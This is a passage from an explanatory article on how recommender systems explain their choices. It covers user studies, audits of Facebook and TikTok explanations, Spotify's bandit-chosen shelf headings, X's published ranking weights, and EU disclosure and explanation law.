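| What participants saw | Highway agent: speed over changing lanes | Pacman agent: blue ghosts over pills |
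|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% | 12% |
| Important moments | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| Important moments with reward bars | 55% | 31% |

With three possible answers, guessing would score about 33%. Only the two highway groups with bars did better than that, and their confidence intervals overlap, so the case for combining the methods is weak. The task also suited the bars, which nearly show the answer, and participants did not have to predict what an agent would do next.

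Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, the method whose separate reward predictions misled the treasure-hunting agent described earlier. The bars still add up to the score that determines the agent's choice, so they are a fair guide to its priorities. But someone who reads them as reward forecasts could be misled, even if they answered every question about the agent's priorities correctly.

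### Feeling informed

Lay people's ratings of an explanation, like the data scientists' ratings, are a poor guide to what they learned. In the Pacman study, people who saw important moments without bars were about as satisfied as those who saw bars (5.3 to 5.4 out of 7), but those who saw bars answered significantly more questions correctly. In the highway study, bars improved people's answers but did not change their confidence or satisfaction.

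Most of the recent user studies of recommender explanations still rely on participants' ratings of the explanations. In the bank-card study described earlier, Černý and colleagues asked their 20 participants whether the counterfactuals had helped them understand the recommendations and made the process seem more reliable. Most agreed and nobody disagreed. The question combined understanding with trust, and the study did not test whether participants could say which purchases would change a recommendation.

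In *Understanding the "Why"*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to rate the "Why am I seeing this?" explanations from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X in described scenarios. Participants were generally satisfied, but many doubted that the platforms were disclosing everything. People who knew more about algorithms gave higher ratings, and their knowledge mattered more than the platform or the style of explanation. Alam and colleagues conclude that better design alone will not make feeds transparent, because users need some knowledge to interpret the explanations. That may be right, but ratings can't show whether the knowledgeable participants understood the explanations better or just found them more familiar.

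Explanations can also be judged by whether users accept the recommendation. RecSys' *Paper Session 1* (2018) summarises experiments by Kleinerman, Rosenfeld and Kraus on dating recommendations, with 287 participants. Explaining why both people might benefit from a match worked better than explaining one side's benefit when accepting had a real downside, such as spending money or risking rejection. It worked worse when accepting had almost no downside. Which explanation was more persuasive therefore depended on the stakes of accepting, which are unrelated to how the recommender made the match.

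### Spotify's explanations as part of the recommendation

Spotify built a system that learns which explanations get people to listen. Its home page arranges music into shelves, and the heading of each shelf is the reason given for what is on it. McInerney, Lacker and colleagues (2018), in *Explore, Exploit, and Explain*, describe a contextual bandit called Bart that chooses the items and the shelves together:

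1. A reward model predicts whether the listener will stream an item on a given shelf, from features such as region, age group, recent listening and time of day.
2. Within each shelf, the bandit picks items one at a time. It usually takes the one with the highest prediction and occasionally takes a random one.
3. It orders the shelves in the same way.

Trying every item with every heading would take far too long, so the reward model represents each feature as a short list of numbers and estimates the effect of a pair from the two lists. This way, evidence about one pairing helps estimate others. Live tests showed a significant improvement in engagement for the items and headings combined.

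The reward does not measure whether a heading is accurate or whether the listener understands it. Suppose the family video service adopted this design and could show Cartoon under "Picked for a child profile" or "Perfect for this evening". If the predicted reward were 0.60 with the first heading and 0.66 with the second, the service would use the second. The viewer would then read a reason that did not contribute to Cartoon's lead over the other items.

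Choosing the item and heading as a pair also lets the heading change the recommendation. If News scored 0.68 under some attractive heading, it would replace Cartoon, and the heading meant to explain the choice would have helped cause it. Any attribution of the choice would then have to treat the heading as part of the item.

Exploration adds another problem, because some viewers read a reason that the service selected at random. If the bandit picks among four headings for an item and explores 10% of the time, each of the three headings with lower predictions appears in 2.5% of cases, so 7.5% of viewers see one of them.

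McInerney and colleagues end by asking whether the reward they maximise approximates satisfaction, a question that matters more for the explanations than for the music. An operator could avoid the worst outcome, a false explanation, by treating accuracy as a hard constraint. It would first test which headings name something that affected the recommendation, then let the bandit choose among those that pass. The bandit could still select the most flattering of several true reasons.

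### What Facebook said about its advertisements

Users cannot run a platform's model, but outside researchers can check its explanations by setting up cases where they already know part of the answer. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues did this for Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018). They used a browser extension to collect 26,000 ads and their explanations from 35 users over five months. They then completed 96 experiments in which they bought ads, aimed them at people whose explanations they could collect, and compared each explanation with the targeting they had chosen.

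Andreou and colleagues call an ad explanation complete if it names every attribute the advertiser used, and correct if it names only attributes the advertiser used. If an advertiser targets people interested in koalas and kangaroos, an explanation that mentions only koalas is incomplete. One that says the advertiser wanted people interested in wallabies is incorrect. If it says only that this *may* be the reason, they call it misleading.

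Facebook's explanations were incomplete. When the researchers targeted people interested in both instant messaging and mobile phones, Facebook named only one of the interests. It chose demographic attributes over interests, and interests over behaviours. Among attributes of the same type, it named the most common one. When the targeting used information from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data, Facebook named the broker but not the information, such as a person's income or the type of home they own.

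An explanation that names only the most common attribute leaves out the most informative one. Suppose half of all users are interested in films and one in 200 is interested in a particular illness, and an advertiser targets people interested in both. The explanation would mention films, although at most 1% of film fans qualify for the ad. Andreou and colleagues warn that a malicious advertiser could exploit this rule by adding a popular attribute to hide a sensitive one. According to Quartz, Facebook responded that it reviews ads to try to catch such attempts before the ads run.

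The explanations were also misleading. Location always appeared as a possible reason, even when the researchers had not specified one.

Even a complete list of targeting attributes would only partly explain why a user saw an advertisement. Targeting determines who is eligible to see an advertisement, and an auction then decides which eligible advertisement appears. In the terms used for the family video service, Facebook described a constraint that the advertisement satisfied but did not explain why it won the auction.

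### What TikTok said about its videos

TikTok announced a similar feature for its main For You feed in December 2022. The announcement, quoted in Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*, described a ranking based on a combination of factors from a person's activity. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) audited the explanations with sockpuppets, automated accounts that follow a script. Because they controlled the accounts, they could compare TikTok's explanations with each account's activity and with information about the videos.

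TikTok explained 34% of the videos it recommended to one account with "You commented on similar videos", although that account had never commented on anything. Many other explanations also conflicted with the accounts' behaviour. Some generic reasons, such as the video's popularity in the user's country, appeared in every explanation, so users couldn't learn from them why one video appeared instead of another.

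This check needs no access to the recommender, because a reason citing an event that never happened is wrong whatever model TikTok uses. However, it can't detect a reason that cites a true fact with no effect on the recommendation. An explanation that Cartoon was recommended because it was evening would pass, since it was evening. To find that the evening made no difference, an auditor would need two accounts that differ only in the time of their visits, and enough visits to average out the recommender's randomness.

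Such comparisons are difficult on a live platform. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) describes about nine person-months of work reproducing earlier audits of how TikTok personalises its feed. In each of 17 scenarios, the researchers ran a pair of accounts through up to four sessions of 250 videos. In most pairs, one account behaved in a particular way, such as liking videos about pets or watching them twice, and the other did not. When both accounts in a pair behaved identically, the hashtags in their feeds overlapped by only about 10%, compared with 35% in an audit from about three and a half years earlier. An auditor who saw two feeds diverge could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the feature under study.

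Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video for longer had the strongest effect on the feed, while the earlier audits had ranked following a creator first. Their evidence for this ranking is thin. Longer watching reduced the similarity between the paired feeds by only 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points, and the results changed with the measure. Most of their accounts' likes and follows were also missing from the data they requested from TikTok, so the recommender may never have received them. TikTok apparently did not record those actions when they came through its website.

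Missing records could make an accurate explanation look incomplete, because it would omit a like that the auditor had scripted. They can't explain why an explanation would cite comments that the account never made, so the 34% result still holds. That result describes TikTok at the time of the audit, and the platform may have rewritten its explanations since. Mosnar and colleagues found that the results of one-off audits often hold only for a short time, and argue for repeated audits.

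### Acting on an explanation

An explanation helps users change their recommendations only if the service responds when they act on it. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on TikTok in *When 'For You' Isn't for You* and found that the feed responds when an account signals interest or disinterest. Marking a video "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to see less of a topic, but TikTok puts the option where users are unlikely to look for it. After accounts stopped signalling disinterest, the unwanted topic came to dominate many of their feeds again.

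A counterfactual such as "you would not have seen this if you had marked similar videos as Not Interested" could be correct today but wrong a few weeks later, because the effect of that feedback fades. Users would need to know this, and also which behaviour most affects their recommendations. If watch time matters more than comments, someone who reads "You commented on similar videos" and stops commenting, but still watches to the end, will see little change in their recommendations.

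Recommenders can offer users controls as an alternative to explanations. In an experiment from the RecSys session, Jin, Tintarev and Verbert gave 240 people different combinations of controls over a music recommender. The controls adjusted the recommendations themselves, the profile of each person's most-played songs, or the algorithm's weights. Control over the recommendations was the most favourable single option. People with more musical knowledge were more likely to accept the results, similar to the effect of algorithmic knowledge in the study by Alam and colleagues. As with the dating experiments, acceptance doesn't show whether people understood what their adjustments did.

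For the family video service, the most useful message might be "A child profile is active, so some titles are hidden", next to a button for switching profiles. The message shows users which feature decided the choice and which constraint applied, and the button lets them make the smallest change that would alter the result. A child shouldn't be able to switch profiles this way, so on a locked profile the service should show the message without the button.

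### What X's published code reveals about one post

X, then still called Twitter, published much of the code behind its feed in March 2023. The system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts for each request. A neural network predicted the probability that the user would take various actions on each post, and a weighted sum of those probabilities gave the score. Filters and adjustments followed, for example to avoid showing too many posts in a row by the same author. The documentation included the weights in use that April:

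| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 |
| Negative feedback, such as "show less often" | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

Anyone could learn from this that a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Suppose the network gave a post a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply, a 0.2% chance of a reply that the author responds to, and a 0.1% chance of negative feedback. The score would be 0.05 + 0.27 + 0.15 − 0.074 = 0.396. The reply term would account for more than half of the score, even though a like was five times as probable.

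A user could not do this calculation for a real post. The probabilities came from a trained network whose parameters X did not release, and from data about the user and the post that only X held. The code described the general procedure, but it didn't include the quantities used to build any one feed or record which filters had acted on a particular request.

In January 2026 X published the code of a replacement built on the architecture of Grok, the language model from its sister company xAI. According to the documentation, X had removed the hand-made features, and the new network predicts actions from a person's history of engagement. The score is still a weighted sum, but X left out the weights' values, so the release revealed less than the 2023 version about the relative importance of a like and a reply.

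The newer design would help with explanations because its network scores each candidate post independently of the others. An attribution of one post's score therefore doesn't depend on what else was in the batch, although the post's place in the feed still does. X could show users the weighted parts of a post's score with little extra work, since the system already calculates them. That would be a reward decomposition for every post, but it would not identify which past actions had produced each probability.

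### The duty to disclose main parameters

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Platforms must also use these terms to explain why they suggest certain information, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, and to describe any options for changing the parameters. If users can choose among several rankings, the control must be easy to reach from where the ranking appears.

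This is a duty to describe the system in general, so a platform could comply without giving a reason for each video or post through a "why this video" button. But Article 26 requires each advertisement to give users direct access to information about its main targeting parameters. And when a platform demotes an upload for breaking its rules, Article 17 generally entitles the person who posted it to a statement of reasons, which in effect explains a binding constraint.

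An operator should write the list differently depending on whether it explains predictions or choices. For the family video service, a list based on attributions of predicted reward would include the evening and omit the suitability limit. A list of what determines the suggestion should include the limit and not the evening.

Article 27 covers platforms that store their users' content and distribute it to the public, such as TikTok, X and online marketplaces. It exempts most firms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A streaming service that shows only films it has licensed is not such a platform, so the Article would not cover the family video service. Article 38 also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling.

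### The right to an explanation of an automated decision

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a more specific right that applies in fewer cases. Those subject to certain automated decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk.

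The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let the person exercise their other rights, including the right to contest the decision. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

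Under the ruling, a national court could find an explanation sufficient if it tells the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. Černý and colleagues cite this passage in support of counterfactual explanations. Publishing source code, as X did, would not meet this standard. A list of Shapley values might not either, since a share of −0.28 doesn't show what would have happened if the feature had been different.

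A counterfactual could help a person understand a decision but omit information they need to contest it. Someone told "You would have been accepted with a higher income" wouldn't learn that the company had recorded the wrong address. To find that error, they need the data used in the decision, which Article 15 also entitles them to request.

People have a right to this explanation when a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Choosing the next video will rarely qualify. A fully automated loan decision would qualify, and an automated decision about who sees a job listing might, depending on the consequences for the person.

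| System | Must disclose main parameters (Article 27) | Must explain an individual decision (GDPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Feed of a large social platform | Yes | Rarely |
| Feed of a small platform | Usually exempt | Rarely |
| Streaming service with licensed films only | No | Rarely |
| Automated refusal of credit | No | Yes |

### Enforcement

The European Commission supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, and national regulators supervise the others. Fines can reach 6% of a platform's worldwide annual turnover. In October 2024 the Commission began investigating the marketplace Temu, partly over whether it had disclosed the main parameters of its recommender. In June 2025 the Commission accepted legally binding commitments from AliExpress, another marketplace, some of which cover the transparency of its recommender.

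As of January 2026, the Commission had fined no platform for breaching Article 27, so it had not settled how specific a list of main parameters must be. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned the design of paid verification badges, the archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. In January 2026 it extended its investigation of X's recommender to cover the switch to the Grok-based system, but that part of the investigation concerns whether X assessed and reduced the recommender's risks, which is a separate duty from explaining the recommender.

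Private cases can move faster. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a feed that doesn't rely on profiling and to keep that setting when they reopen the app. A person can challenge an individual decision under the GDPR by complaining to a data protection authority or going to court, as the customer in Austria did over a €10 phone contract.
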